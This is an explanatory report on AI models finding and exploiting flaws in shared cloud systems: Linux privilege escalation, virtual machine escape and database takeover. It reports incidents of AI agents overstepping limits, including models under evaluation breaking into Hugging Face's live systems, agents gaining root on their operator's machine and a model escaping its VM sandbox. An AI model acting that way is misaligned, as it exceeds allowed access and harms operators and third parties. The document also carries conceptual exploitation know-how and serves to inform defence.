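# AI models and attacks on shared cloud systems and critical infrastructure: privilege escalation, virtual machine escape and database takeover

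## How cloud computers are shared and what keeps customers apart

Cloud computing means renting computers over a network. A provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) pools large numbers of machines in data centres, and its customers use processing power, storage and ready-made services from that pool, usually without knowing which machine they are on. A customer whose programs or data share machines with those of other customers is called a tenant, and a system shared in this way is called multi-tenant. Tenants have no reason to trust one another. A clinic's booking system and a stranger's experiment may run on the same physical machine at the same time, and software provides most of the protection that keeps the stranger from reading the clinic's records.

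Like all large programs, that software has mistakes, and some of them let an attacker through. Finding one and building a working attack on it used to require a specialist, who often needed weeks. In April 2026, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that a model from their company, Anthropic, could do both in every major operating system when a user told it to. How much this matters for a shared cloud depends on which layer of software fails.

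### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a patient opens the clinic's website and looks for available appointments. The request travels over the internet to the provider's data centre, where the provider's network delivers it to the clinic's web application.

The application probably runs in a container, which gives a program its own view of the system, with its own files, list of running programs and network address. Containers use few resources and start quickly because all those on a machine share the same operating-system core. That sharing also makes them a weak barrier between customers. In *CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565, CVE-2025-52881* (2025), a bulletin about flaws in container software, AWS says that it does not consider containers a security boundary and never relies on them to keep its customers apart. On AWS, then, the containers next to the clinic's application should be the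 clinic's own. Where a service does run different customers' containers side by side, only the shared core separates them.

That core, the kernel, controls the hardware and what each program may do. A program that wants to open a file or send data must go through the kernel, which checks the account the program runs under. Ordinary accounts cannot alter the kernel, and Carlini and colleagues explain that this rule keeps one user of a machine out of another user's files. One account, root, has full control of the machine.

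The clinic's kernel runs inside a virtual machine, a complete computer imitated in software. All Things Distributed's *Reinventing virtualization with the AWS Nitro System* (2020) defines the hypervisor as the program that creates virtual machines and isolates them from each other. The physical machine and its own system are the host, and each virtual machine on it is a guest. The hypervisor gives every guest a share of the processor's time and a region of memory, and it ensures that no address a guest can use leads into another guest's region. A tenant is normally root in its own guest and can replace the guest's kernel, so the hypervisor must keep guests isolated even when all the software above it is hostile. Nearly everything in the public cloud runs inside a virtual machine, and providers design their systems on the assumption that neighbouring tenants are attackers.

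Making a hypervisor smaller can make it safer. AWS (2024) describes its own as deliberately minimal, with separate cards handling storage and networking. More recently, the company has tried to prove part of it correct. Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, describes a small component that alone handles access to guests' memory and processor state, along with a mathematical proof that one guest cannot read or change another's private data. Unlike testing, which can only sample a program's behaviour, a proof covers every case within its scope. This proof covers the operations that start, run and shut down a virtual machine, and it assumes that the compiler and the hardware work correctly. The component comes only with machines built on one recent AWS processor.

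The application still needs the list of appointments, which is stored in a managed database. The provider installs, updates and backs up the database software, and gives the clinic a network address and an account. The application's request leaves the guest and crosses the provider's internal network to the database engine, the program that stores the data and answers queries. The engine checks the clinic's account and returns the rows that account may read. Some providers run a separate engine for each customer in its own virtual machine, so the hypervisor still separates them. Others keep many customers' databases in one engine, where only the engine's permission checks separate them. In both arrangements, customers do not normally get root on the database server, so the engine also separates customers from the provider.

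The answer then goes back to the patient. The clinic has relied on a kernel, a hypervisor and a database engine that many other customers also use, so a single failure can affect many of them too.

### Flaws, exploits and scores

A vulnerability is a mistake that lets someone do what the system's rules forbid. The public catalogue includes only those that affect confidentiality, integrity or availability, meaning that somebody can read data, change it or stop the service. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability to gain unauthorised access. Gaining that access often takes more than one vulnerability. A kernel flaw may allow only a single forbidden action, such as reading a piece of protected memory, so an attacker needs an exploit chain, which uses several vulnerabilities in turn.

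A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not know about when somebody finds or uses it. A known flaw, or N-day, is one already disclosed, often with a fix that some machines still lack. Carlini and colleagues attribute a large share of real harm to known flaws and consider them in some ways more dangerous than zero-days, because the fix shows attackers where the mistake was and they can try to write an exploit before the fix is installed. The patch gap is the time between writing a fix and installing it on the machines that need it.

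Each disclosed vulnerability receives a CVE number, such as CVE-2026-53359, so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. Most also receive a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In its current versions, scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are "high" and scores of 9.0 or above are "critical". According to the security company Sophos, an assessor must judge whether the attack works over a network or only from the machine itself, how complex it is, what privileges it requires, whether a user must do something first, and how badly it would affect the vulnerable system and, in version 4, other systems.

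These are judgements, and assessors differ. CVE-2026-53359, also known as Januscape, is a Linux flaw that endangers the boundary between guest and host. *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available* (Arnold, 2026) scores it 8.4 for Ubuntu Linux and lists other published scores of 7.8, 8.8 and 9.3. Part of the spread comes from different versions of the scoring system, but 8.4 and 9.3 are both version 4 scores, and the first is rated high while the second is rated critical. A high score also does not mean that harm is likely, and *Vulnerability Metrics*, from the US government's National Vulnerability Database, warns that CVSS does not measure risk. The basic score describes only the flaw, not whether a particular organisation runs the software or exposes it to anyone.

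### Three classes of failure

| Class | Boundary that fails | Access the attacker must already have | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local privilege escalation | The kernel, between an ordinary account and root | A limited account or a running program on the machine | Root on that machine |
| Virtual machine escape | The hypervisor, between a guest and its host | Control of a guest, usually as root | The host, or other guests on it |
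| Database takeover | The database engine, between an account and what lies outside its permissions | A connection to the database, often with an ordinary account | The database's contents, its administrator account or the server it runs on |

AWS's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026) is a typical notice of local privilege escalation. It describes a flaw in the Linux kernel that could let a logged-in local user obtain higher privileges. Januscape belongs in the middle row. The attacker starts as root in a guest, can crash the host and may be able to compromise it or the other guests. In a public cloud, anyone with a payment card can rent a guest and be root in it within minutes. The tenants at risk cannot repair the flaw themselves because the fix has to go into the host's kernel. Arnold advised people who run their own hosts to switch off the optional feature that contained the flaw until the fix was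 ready.

Remote code execution, which means making a machine run the attacker's code over a network, falls under more than one category in the table. It can affect any program that listens for connections, including a database engine, and is one way for an outsider to gain the initial access that local privilege escalation requires.

### What an AI agent does

An agent is an AI model that works towards a goal over many steps with tools such as a command line. In Anthropic's setup for Mythos Preview, Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code in a container without internet access and asked the model, in about a paragraph, to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a mistake might be, ran the program to check, and repeated this as needed, sometimes adding its own debugging code. It then either wrote a bug report or stated that it had found nothing.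 For large projects, the researchers ran many copies at once on different files, and a final copy judged whether each reported bug was real and worth attention.

Much of the searching fails, so finding serious flaws takes many runs. A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total. The run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be.

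The method works best on bugs that a tool can clearly confirm. A standard checking tool detects when a program accesses memory it should not, and all 112 bugs that Anthropic reported to the makers of the Firefox browser from an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, were real. Logic flaws are harder to confirm because the code runs without crashing but permits something it should forbid, as when a login check lets in a person without a password. This matters particularly for databases, because much of their protection consists of permission checks.

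An agent builds an exploit through the same cycle, but with a harder goal. It writes an attempt, runs it against a test copy, checks what went wrong and corrects it, repeating until the attempt gains access it should not have or the budget runs out.

Exploits accurately described as written by AI can differ greatly in how much human help the model needed. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview in the evening to find remote code execution flaws, and by morning it had produced a complete exploit. The model also found a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, now CVE-2026-4747, that let an outsider without an account gain root access to certain file servers. It wrote the exploit with no help after the first request. An outside company got Opus 4.6 to exploit the same flaw, but a person had to guide it.

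### Finding, exploiting and attacking

A model may be able to find a flaw but not exploit it, or exploit it but not carry out an attack on a live, defended organisation. News reports often treat these three abilities as one.

The search for a flaw usually ends with a proof of concept, an input that triggers the flaw. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) points out that this shows only that the bug is real and reachable, not whether an attacker could do harm with it. Mythos Preview, for example, found a flaw in a hypervisor in production use that let a malicious guest corrupt the host's memory, but it could not turn the flaw into a working exploit. It also found Linux kernel flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network. After several thousand scans, the kernel's layered defences had kept it from exploiting any of them, and its only successful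 Linux exploits were local.

The Linux vendor Red Hat made a similar point about five kernel bugs that an Anthropic researcher had found with an earlier Claude model. It rated two of them low and two moderate in its own products, and decided that the fifth was not a security issue. These ratings deserve some skepticism because they appear in a text that also promotes Red Hat's products, but the company gave specific reasons for them, such as that outsiders cannot normally reach some of the affected services.

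To measure exploitation separately, researchers give the model a known flaw. In ExploitGym, a test by several universities, the model receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and must then run code with privileges it should not have. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of 898 flaws, with two hours for each and the standard defences off. *ExploitGym* (2026) reports that switching the defences on cut success rates substantially, but not to zero. Those figures are from the spring, and newer models have surpassed them. In September, OpenAI announced that its model Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a related test built on flaws in a browser component. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, the company also tested it on 20 more recent ones. During that test, the model found and used two zero-days it had not been given.

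Attacking an organisation requires different skills from building an exploit. The attacker has to get in, learn the layout of the network, collect passwords and keys, move from machine to machine and avoid notice. A new exploit may help, but weak passwords can make it unnecessary. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) makes the same distinction. A model reaches the company's "Critical" level if it can either build zero-day exploits for many hardened real systems without human help or plan and execute new kinds of attack from start to finish.

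Evaluators test this last ability on simulated networks called cyber ranges. On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, about a hardened range with no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, without human help and with their safeguards off. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, adds that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before. Unlike a company with a security team, Zero Energy had no active defenders. Earlier that year AISI had listed this among the limitations of its ranges, along with the lack of any penalty for setting off alarms.

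In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation with reduced safeguards also broke into the live internal systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

The three abilities have so far spread unevenly among criminals. Early in November, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC described a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI, but found that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).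 The attackers were using AI to exploit known weaknesses faster and more cheaply.

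## Local privilege escalation, from an ordinary account to full control

### How a kernel separates accounts

The processor enforces the most basic part of the separation with two modes. In kernel mode, code can use any memory and any device. In user mode, it can use only the memory that the kernel has set aside for it. Ordinary programs run in user mode, even when root starts them. If a program tries to use memory outside its share, the processor interrupts it and passes control to the kernel. When a program needs something beyond its own memory, such as the contents of a file, it makes a system call, a request that switches the processor into kernel mode at a point the kernel's programmers chose. The kernel carries out or rejects the request, then switches the processor back to user mode.

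The kernel records which account each program runs under. When a program asks to open a file, the kernel decides whether to refuse by comparing that account with the file's permissions, which state who may read or change it. Root, which is account number 0 on Linux, passes almost every such check. Linux also lets an administrator grant some of root's powers separately, so that a program can reconfigure the network, for example, without running as root.

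The check is vulnerable because the record and the permissions are only data, stored in the kernel's memory and on the disk respectively. An attacker who can change them doesn't need to bypass the check, because the kernel will perform it correctly on the altered data and reach the wrong result.

Memory errors are one way to do this. Programmers write most kernels in C, which lets code read or write at an address without checking what belongs there. In a buffer overflow, the kernel writes past the end of a block of memory into whatever comes next. In a use-after-free, it releases a block but keeps using the old address, although something else may now occupy that space. If an ordinary program can influence what the kernel writes, or what occupies the released block, it may be able to change data that it could never reach itself. The processor does not stop the write because it comes from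 the kernel, which may write anywhere.

Timing errors, or race conditions, arise because a kernel serves many programs at once. It may check a fact, wait for another task to finish, and then act on what it found. If a second request has changed things in the meantime, the kernel acts on stale information, like a bank clerk who checks a balance and goes to fetch the cash while a colleague empties the account. Programmers prevent this with locks, which make other requests wait. But a large kernel has many locks, and ordinary testing can miss a mistake in one for years, because the error may appear only when two events happen within a tiny fraction of a second of each other.

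Kernel developers expect some mistakes to get through, so they add defences that make those mistakes harder to exploit. Linux, for instance, places its code and data at random addresses. Carlini and colleagues explain that an attacker who can only write to memory then does not know what the write will hit, and needs a second flaw that reveals where things are. They expect defences that only make an attack tedious to lose much of their value, because a model run at scale gets through tedious steps quickly. They expect hard barriers, including random addresses, to hold up better. But the distinction is not very sharp, because Mythos Preview got past the random addresses in some of its exploits by finding one more flaw, and a model makes that kind of extra work easier.

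### Why "local" misleads in the cloud

A local attack starts from a program already running on the machine. On a home computer, that roughly means an attack by someone at a keyboard in the same building. In a data centre, the attacker can be a remote customer, because the provider sells strangers the ability to run programs on its machines.

Some attackers pay for an account. A cheap web-hosting plan may put hundreds of customers on one machine, each with a limited account. Other attackers break in. If a clinic's booking application has a flaw that lets a visitor run commands, those commands run under the application's limited account, and the attacker can then use a kernel flaw to gain root access. Local privilege escalation is often the second stage of a remote attack like this. Anthropic's researchers built such an attack together with Mythos Preview. They combined a browser flaw, an escape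 from the browser's protective sandbox and a local privilege escalation to make a web page that let its author write to the operating-system kernel on the computer of anyone who opened it.

A program in a container also counts as local, since it makes its system calls to the same kernel as every other container on the machine. This matters most where the containers belong to different people. When a Linux flaw nicknamed Copy Fail became public in April 2026, Bugcrowd, a company that organises bug hunting, ranked three kinds of affected set-up highest: Kubernetes clusters with several tenants (Kubernetes runs containers across many machines), shared machines that build and test customers' code, and sandboxes that execute code for AI systems. It advised patching at the standard priority where each tenant had a separate virtual machine, because the damage would stay inside that machine. Services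 whose customers share no host kernel, such as AWS's Fargate, were not affected.

Copy Fail is CVE-2026-31431, the flaw in the AWS notice described above. An ordinary account on most kinds of Linux released since 2017 could use it to become root, and according to Microsoft's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026), a working exploit was already circulating. Its severity score was only 7.8, below "critical", because the scoring system gives a lower score to flaws that require the attacker to be on the machine already. That is reasonable for a laptop, but on a shared build server everyone who submits code meets that requirement.

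A patch gap can last for weeks even when nobody has behaved badly. According to Tenable's *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)*, a researcher reported the flaw to the kernel's security team on 23 March, the developers committed a fix on 1 April, and the public announcement followed on 29 April. Four weeks after the fix, some major distributions, the packaged versions of Linux that people install, had still not shipped it. The University of Toronto told its staff to patch shared machines and container hosts as soon as possible (University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026)).

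### Dirty Frag, a flaw without a fix

A week later, on 7 May 2026, the security researcher Hyunwoo Kim published a worse exploit, Dirty Frag, which chains two kernel flaws, CVE-2026-43284 and CVE-2026-43500. It reliably turned a limited account into root on most Linux distributions. TechRadar's *Another major Linux security flaw revealed* reports that the underlying problem is nine years old.

Someone who finds a vulnerability normally keeps it secret until the developers have a fix ready. But according to heise online's *Dirty Frag*, other people had apparently published information too early, and Kim felt compelled to release his findings while every affected machine was still vulnerable. He included a working demonstration, which made real attacks more likely, as the University of Toronto's *Linux kernel privilege escalation vulnerability “Dirty Flag”* (2026) pointed out. Administrators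 could protect themselves only by switching off the affected parts of the kernel, which broke a networked file system called AFS and a widely used kind of virtual private network, the encrypted link many organisations use to connect offices and staff. Administrators who depended on either had to choose between losing it and leaving their machines open to attackers seeking root access.

Heise online counted Dirty Frag as the third flaw or combination of this kind in two weeks. AI does not appear to have played any part in finding it. Kim is credited with no mention of an AI tool, whereas the university's notice on Copy Fail two weeks earlier had mentioned AI-assisted analysis. So people can still find very serious kernel flaws without AI, and the flaws AI finds do not cause a new kind of harm. AI might change how often administrators face such a choice, and how much skill and money someone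 needs to bring it about.

### Mythos Preview on Linux and other systems

Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview had chained two, three or sometimes four flaws to get from an ordinary account to root on Linux in nearly a dozen cases. The model also wrote exploits for other operating systems, including some whose source code is secret. For those, it reconstructed plausible source code from the compiled program, searched that code for mistakes, and checked what it found against the compiled program.

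In almost all cases, people became involved only after the model had reported a flaw. They checked the results, and professional reviewers examined serious findings before Anthropic sent them to the software's maintainers. Maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws when Anthropic published, so the company could describe hardly any of them. Instead, it published cryptographic fingerprints of some reports, which reveal nothing about the contents but let anyone confirm later that the reports existed on that date. The researchers acknowledge that a fingerprint cannot show that the exploit in a report works.

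Anthropic could give more detail about older flaws because fixes had been out for over a year. The researchers gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known memory errors filed against the Linux kernel in 2024 and 2025. The model picked 40 that it judged exploitable and tried to write a privilege escalation exploit for each, combining it with other flaws where needed. More than half of the attempts succeeded. Anthropic wrote up two of them. One took half a day and cost under $1,000 at its customer prices, and the other took less than a day and cost under $2,000. A skilled researcher has historically needed days to weeks for the same job.

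Those two prices are for successes that the researchers chose because they showed the model at its best, and they exclude failed attempts. Both exploits also required permission to administer the network, which Linux does not grant by default and most hardened machines withhold. Carlini and colleagues say that all the exploits in their report ran with every defence enabled, so "hardened" there must mean that the kernel's own protections were on, not that the attacker's account was as limited as possible. They add that they were reporting several exploits of similar complexity that used unknown flaws and needed no special permission.

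The model may also have remembered exploits from its training data. In a few cases it referred to published instructions for exploiting the flaw it was working on. The researchers doubt that memory explains the results, because the exploits were about as sophisticated as those the model wrote for unpublished flaws. That seems right for the model's general ability, but memory could still have raised the success rate of more than half, which comes entirely from known flaws.

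An attacker does not always need an original exploit. According to SecurityWeek, on 19 July 2026 some of OpenAI's agents used a publicly known Linux kernel flaw to gain root on one of the company's machines.

### Searches that people steered

Most of the AI-assisted discoveries of kernel flaws made public over the summer came from people and models working together. The best documented flaw is CVE-2026-64600, which the security company Qualys found in XFS, the part of the Linux kernel that arranges files on disk in many business systems. It is a timing error that could let an ordinary account overwrite protected files and so become root.

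Qualys' *RefluXFS* (2026) describes how researchers and Mythos Preview divided the work of finding and exploiting a kernel flaw. The researchers chose to look for a timing error resembling Dirty COW, a notorious Linux flaw from 2016. They directed Mythos Preview to the kernel's memory and file management code, and narrowed their instructions over several rounds. The model identified the error, produced a working exploit and wrote a first draft of the public advisory. The researchers then reviewed the model's reasoning, reproduced the exploit themselves, independently verified each technical claim and corrected the draft against their own tests. They also agreed on a publication date with the kernel's developers, so fixed kernels were available when Qualys announced the flaw on 22 July.

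The flaw had been in the kernel since 2017. It affected default installations of Red Hat Enterprise Linux, Oracle Linux, Fedora and Amazon Linux, but affected Debian, Ubuntu and SUSE only if someone had chosen XFS during installation. Qualys estimated that more than 16.4 million systems were potentially affected, based on data from an inventory product it sells.

Containers gave no protection because their restrictions, like the kernel's memory defences, don't cover the layer that allocates disk space. An attack left no trace in the kernel's log, and the altered file survived a restart, so a later patch would fix the vulnerability without reversing changes an intruder had already made. Qualys knew of no practical workaround, so administrators had to install a new kernel and restart the machine, which interrupts everyone using it. The UAE Cyber Security Council advised organisations to include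 shared hosting and multi-tenant systems among the first they patched.

Qualys concludes from this that capable models had been widely available for some time and that what had been missing was direction. Its own account supports the point about direction, because its researchers needed several rounds to steer the model to the right place. The claim about availability is hard to accept. Mythos Preview was available only to selected partners, and Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, had a success rate near zero when it tried to develop exploits by itself. Good direction would probably have helped Opus 4.6 find the mistake, but it is much less clear that the model would then have produced a working exploit.

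Accounts of Copy Fail also differ on how much credit the AI deserves. Bugcrowd attributes the discovery to Xint Code, an AI system made by the security company Theori, working for about an hour from a single instruction. SC Media, drawing on Theori's own description, reports that the work began with an insight by the researcher Taeyang Lee, who had been studying how two parts of the kernel interact and then applied Xint Code to his research. Both accounts can be true. If so, the search took about an hour after an expert had decided where to look, and someone without Lee's knowledge should not expect to repeat it that quickly.

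Two more cases followed in July. Nebula Security announced GhostLock (CVE-2026-43499), a use-after-free that its AI platform VEGA had found and that had been in the kernel since 2011. Whittaker (2026), in *AI Uncovers a 15-Year-Old Linux Kernel Root Vulnerability Hidden Since 2011*, reports that the company's exploit took about five seconds to get from an ordinary account to root, succeeded 97% of the time, and could also break out of containers. Another use-after-free that led to root emerged two weeks later, in code that schedules network traffic. Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Assisted Bug Hunt Uncovers Linux Kernel 0-Day in net/sched*, credits AI-assisted research with that discovery too.

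### GPT-6 Astra without expert advice

When a person guides a model's research, it is difficult to tell how much of a discovery is the model's own work. OpenAI says that in most research with agents, a human expert supplies ideas, directs the agent to a promising part of the software and redirects it when it reaches a dead end. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test designed to remove this uncertainty. The company's experts supervised the model for safety and checked its results, but the rules barred them from giving it knowledge or ideas or influencing the direction of its research.

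Astra received a goal, the target's source code and finished builds, and common research tools such as debuggers. It could use published work on the web and run up to 64 subagents, copies that work on parts of a task at the same time. One target was the kernel of a widely deployed operating system in a hardened configuration. Within 12 hours, Astra had found multiple previously unknown flaws in the latest source code and built a working local privilege escalation exploit. This result was part of the evidence for OpenAI's "Critical" rating of the model.

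OpenAI's two accounts differ on whether the exploit used one flaw or several. On 1 September, the company wrote that Astra had chained several flaws together to go from an unprivileged user to root. The system card, published two days later, says the model found several flaws but used one of them to complete the exploit. The difference matters a little, because an attack that needs only one flaw is simpler and would suggest that fewer of the kernel's defences stood in the way. The system card is more detailed and probably more reliable.

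Outsiders cannot judge how hard the target was, or even whether it was Linux, because OpenAI withheld the product names, the detailed configurations and the workings of the exploits. That was the responsible choice, since some systems might still lack a fix. OpenAI also had Astra write reports and patches for the flaws, and passed the findings to the maintainers. The companion test on a browser shows why configuration details matter. Astra first succeeded there after 29 hours, but the experts then discovered that the build lacked some of the protections in the version people use. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its exploit to the official release.

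Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reported a more cautious result on its own targets. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws but had no success against fully hardened targets. Irregular's targets may have been tougher, since "hardened" covers a wide range of configurations, or Astra may have had less time and fewer subagents. The single success in 12 hours shows that these models can get root access without an expert guiding them, but not how often they would succeed.

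### Root exploits for 948 flaws

On 4 November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described an automated pipeline in which scout and analyst agents searched the Linux kernel for flaws. Later stages validated the candidates, assessed whether an attacker could exploit them, and wrote patches. The pipeline used an unreleased model that specialises in security. In one run, it validated 948 local privilege escalation flaws and generated patches for them, at an API cost of $1.2 million. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, adds that the agents built working root exploits for all 948, at roughly $1,280 each.

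That figure is similar to the one Anthropic gave in April, but it covers more work. Anthropic reported the cost of exploiting one known flaw, in a case it had picked from its successes. OpenAI's average divides the cost of the whole run by the number of flaws that survived validation, so it includes the search and the failed attempts. It still leaves out the salaries of the people who built the pipeline. An attacker with the same tools would need to spend far less than $1.2 million, since one good flaw is enough, though the first $1,280 might not be enough to find it.

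About a third of the 948 flaws were already under public discussion, according to *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel flaws* (Fadilpašić, 2026), which leaves more than 600 that apparently were not. The word "patched" in the headline is an overstatement, because a generated patch protects nobody until the kernel's maintainers accept it, the distributions ship it and administrators restart their machines. The number of flaws also doesn't show how many computers are at risk, because many parts of the Linux kernel are optional and a flaw in one of them threatens only the machines that use it.

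Even after those deductions, the number is startling. Copy Fail, Dirty Frag and the XFS flaw were each an emergency for administrators around the world, and each had gone unnoticed for most of a decade in some of the most closely examined code in existence. The November run suggests that there were many similar mistakes, which had stayed hidden mainly because looking for them took so much skilled labour. OpenAI also found that stronger models uncover more flaws, so the 948 that one model found in one run are probably not all of them.

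## Virtual machine escape, from a guest to its host

A tenant who rents a virtual machine already has root access inside it. To gain more, the tenant has to escape to the host or to other customers' guests, which requires a flaw in the hypervisor or in the host software that supports it. Such flaws have been rare enough that people routinely use virtual machines to isolate programs they don't trust, including AI agents. A tester at the security company Trail of Bits did this until August 2026, when he asked a model to break out and it succeeded. He describes how it did so in the company's *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*.

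### What a hypervisor has to expose

Most of a guest's instructions run directly on the processor at nearly full speed, without involving the hypervisor. When the guest attempts something that involves the rest of the machine, such as writing to a disk, the processor pauses it and passes control to the hypervisor, which carries out the operation and lets the guest continue. Each of these interruptions gives host software input to process, and an attacker who controls the guest can choose that input.

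Part of the hypervisor's job is managing memory. The guest's kernel runs as though it had a whole computer's memory to itself, but its addresses may correspond to real memory anywhere on the host. The hypervisor keeps tables that translate each guest address into a real one, and it must keep them correct while the guest's kernel constantly rearranges its programs' memory. One wrong entry can give a guest access to memory that belongs to the host or another tenant.

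An operating system also relies on devices such as a disk, a clock, a network card and often a screen. The guests on a host cannot all control the real devices, so software imitates a set for each guest. Tokarev (2025), in *Escaping the Guest*, describes how this works for the graphics card in VirtualBox, an Oracle hypervisor used mainly on desktop computers. The guest puts drawing commands into memory that it shares with the host and then sends a signal. The processor pauses the guest, and VirtualBox carries out the commands in order. When a page scrolls inside the guest, a program on the host therefore copies data within its own memory using numbers that the guest supplied, and it has to check those numbers correctly every time.

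Linux hosts commonly run virtual machines using KVM, a part of the host's kernel that handles the processor and memory, and QEMU, a program that imitates the devices. A flaw in KVM gives an attacker direct access to the host's kernel. An attacker who takes over QEMU may still need a local privilege escalation to become root, because QEMU often runs under a limited account.

Networking involves both kinds of code. A guest's packet goes through an emulated network card and then through more host software on its way out. Some of that software is easy to overlook. The Trail of Bits tester had never heard of the networking library his own virtual machines relied on until the model attacked it. On other hosts, packets go to the kernel's general networking code, which every Linux machine uses and hardly anyone would think of as part of a hypervisor.

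Customers usually want more than this minimum. Some want to run virtual machines inside their virtual machines (nested virtualisation), which requires the hypervisor to translate addresses through an extra layer. Others want faster disks or a graphical display. Each feature adds code that reads input from the guest. During the Trail of Bits test, the model found a flaw in QEMU's display code but could not use it because the tester was running his guest without a display.

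AWS (2026) fixed a flaw, CVE-2026-5747, in an optional feature of Firecracker, its minimal hypervisor. The feature is an alternative way of connecting virtual devices and is off by default. Disabling it removes the danger but can make disks and networks slower. In its acknowledgement, AWS thanks Anthropic for reporting the flaw but does not mention an AI model.

### Januscape, sixteen years in KVM

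Januscape (CVE-2026-53359), the flaw whose severity scores vary so widely, also involves nested virtualisation, an optional feature. Hyunwoo Kim found the flaw in KVM's memory management and made it public in July 2026, two months after publishing Dirty Frag. Paganini (2026), in *Januscape*, dates the mistake to August 2010. Code inside a guest could use it to corrupt the host kernel's memory on both Intel and AMD processors. No earlier publicly documented escape from KVM had worked on both.

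Kim had submitted the flaw to kvmCTF, an ongoing competition in which Google pays researchers for breaking out of a guest on a test host. Google has good reason to run it, since much of its cloud depends on KVM. Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026) reports that Google paid the top reward of $250,000 for Januscape.

The payment helps show how serious the flaw was. The public demonstration only crashes the host, and writing about Januscape on 11 July, Arnold reported only that some reports claimed a full exploit existed. Google reserves its top reward for a full escape, so Kim presumably showed the company one. It was still a competition entry rather than an attack, and UW–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* reported no known malicious use when the university told its administrators to speed up their patching.

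To carry out an attack, the attacker must be root in a guest, or at least able to change the guest's kernel. The host must have a standard 64-bit Intel or AMD processor and offer nested virtualisation to its guests. In a public cloud, almost any customer meets the first requirement and most machines have a suitable processor, so exposure depends mainly on whether the host offers nested virtualisation. Linux Pro Magazine's *New Linux Flaw Lets Attackers Escape VMs* quotes Kim as saying that public clouds with many tenants, including Google's and Amazon's, are particularly threatened. Arnold adds that customers are unaffected if their provider does not allow nested virtualisation.

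Januscape can also allow local privilege escalation on a machine that runs no virtual machines. An ordinary user who is allowed to create one could attack KVM from inside it and become root on the machine. Ubuntu's default settings prevent this by letting only root and a group of trusted users start virtual machines through KVM. Programs in ordinary containers cannot start them either, but those in containers with extra privileges sometimes can, and Arnold advises against considering those containers safe.

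AI apparently had no part in finding Januscape. Published accounts credit Kim and mention no AI tool, although researchers do not always list their tools. Kim's output in 2026 was unusual. The CyberSec Guru's *Januscape (CVE-2026-53359)* counts it as his third Linux disclosure in about two months. In June he had published ITScape (CVE-2026-46316), the first publicly demonstrated escape from KVM on Arm processors, which have a different design and are used in phones and some cloud servers. He then found another escape from KVM on Intel and AMD machines, CVE-2026-64561, which The CyberSec Guru's *Zapscape* describes. A skilled specialist who knows where a program is weak can often find several flaws there in quick succession, so this pace does not show that Kim used a model.

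### Early finds by AI models

The first attempts to find escapes with AI needed a great deal of human design. Tokarev and his colleagues at the security company Cyera, who published their work in December 2025, began by running Semgrep, a tool that scans source code for suspicious patterns, on VirtualBox's graphics code. It produced more than four million characters of warnings, nearly all of them worthless. They then tried using Claude 4.1 Opus to sort the warnings, but this also failed because the model received small pieces of code in isolation and would report a check as missing when the program had already made it elsewhere.

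They then stopped using the model as a filter and instructed it to follow data from the guest through the code, step by step, and decide whether a guest could reach each suspected mistake. The instructions defined the relevant kinds of flaw, gave examples, and listed things to ignore. Cyera's summary calls this fine-tuning, which normally means training a model further, but Tokarev explains that the team changed only the instructions.

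The first serious lead was wrong. The model reported a timing error in which one request would release a block of memory while another was still using it. The report was convincing, and the researchers spent some time trying without success to make the two requests collide. After they gave the model more of the surrounding code, it worked out that VirtualBox handles these requests one at a time, so the collision could never happen.

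The second lead was a real flaw, a faulty check in the virtual graphics card that let a guest read and write host memory outside the area set aside for the card. The model produced a working test program in under half an hour, and Tokarev would have expected to spend about three days on it. The researchers used the program to crash the hypervisor. They reported the flaw, now CVE-2025-53024, to Oracle, which confirmed it but told them that the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys vulnerabilities from researchers, had already reported it.

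The duplicate report is good evidence that the flaw was worth finding, but it also means that someone had found it without Cyera's method. Tokarev estimated that the models of the time could keep track of two or three steps of an attack, whereas a complex exploit chain might need 15 to 30.

The hypervisor flaw that Mythos Preview found but could not exploit, reported in April 2026, was harder to find because it was in a program written to prevent this kind of mistake. Carlini and colleagues describe the target only as a memory-safe virtual machine monitor in production use. A virtual machine monitor is the program that runs guests, and here the term means much the same as hypervisor. A memory-safe language, such as Rust, stops a program from reading or writing outside the memory it should use, which ought to rule out the errors that cause most of the harm in kernels written in C.

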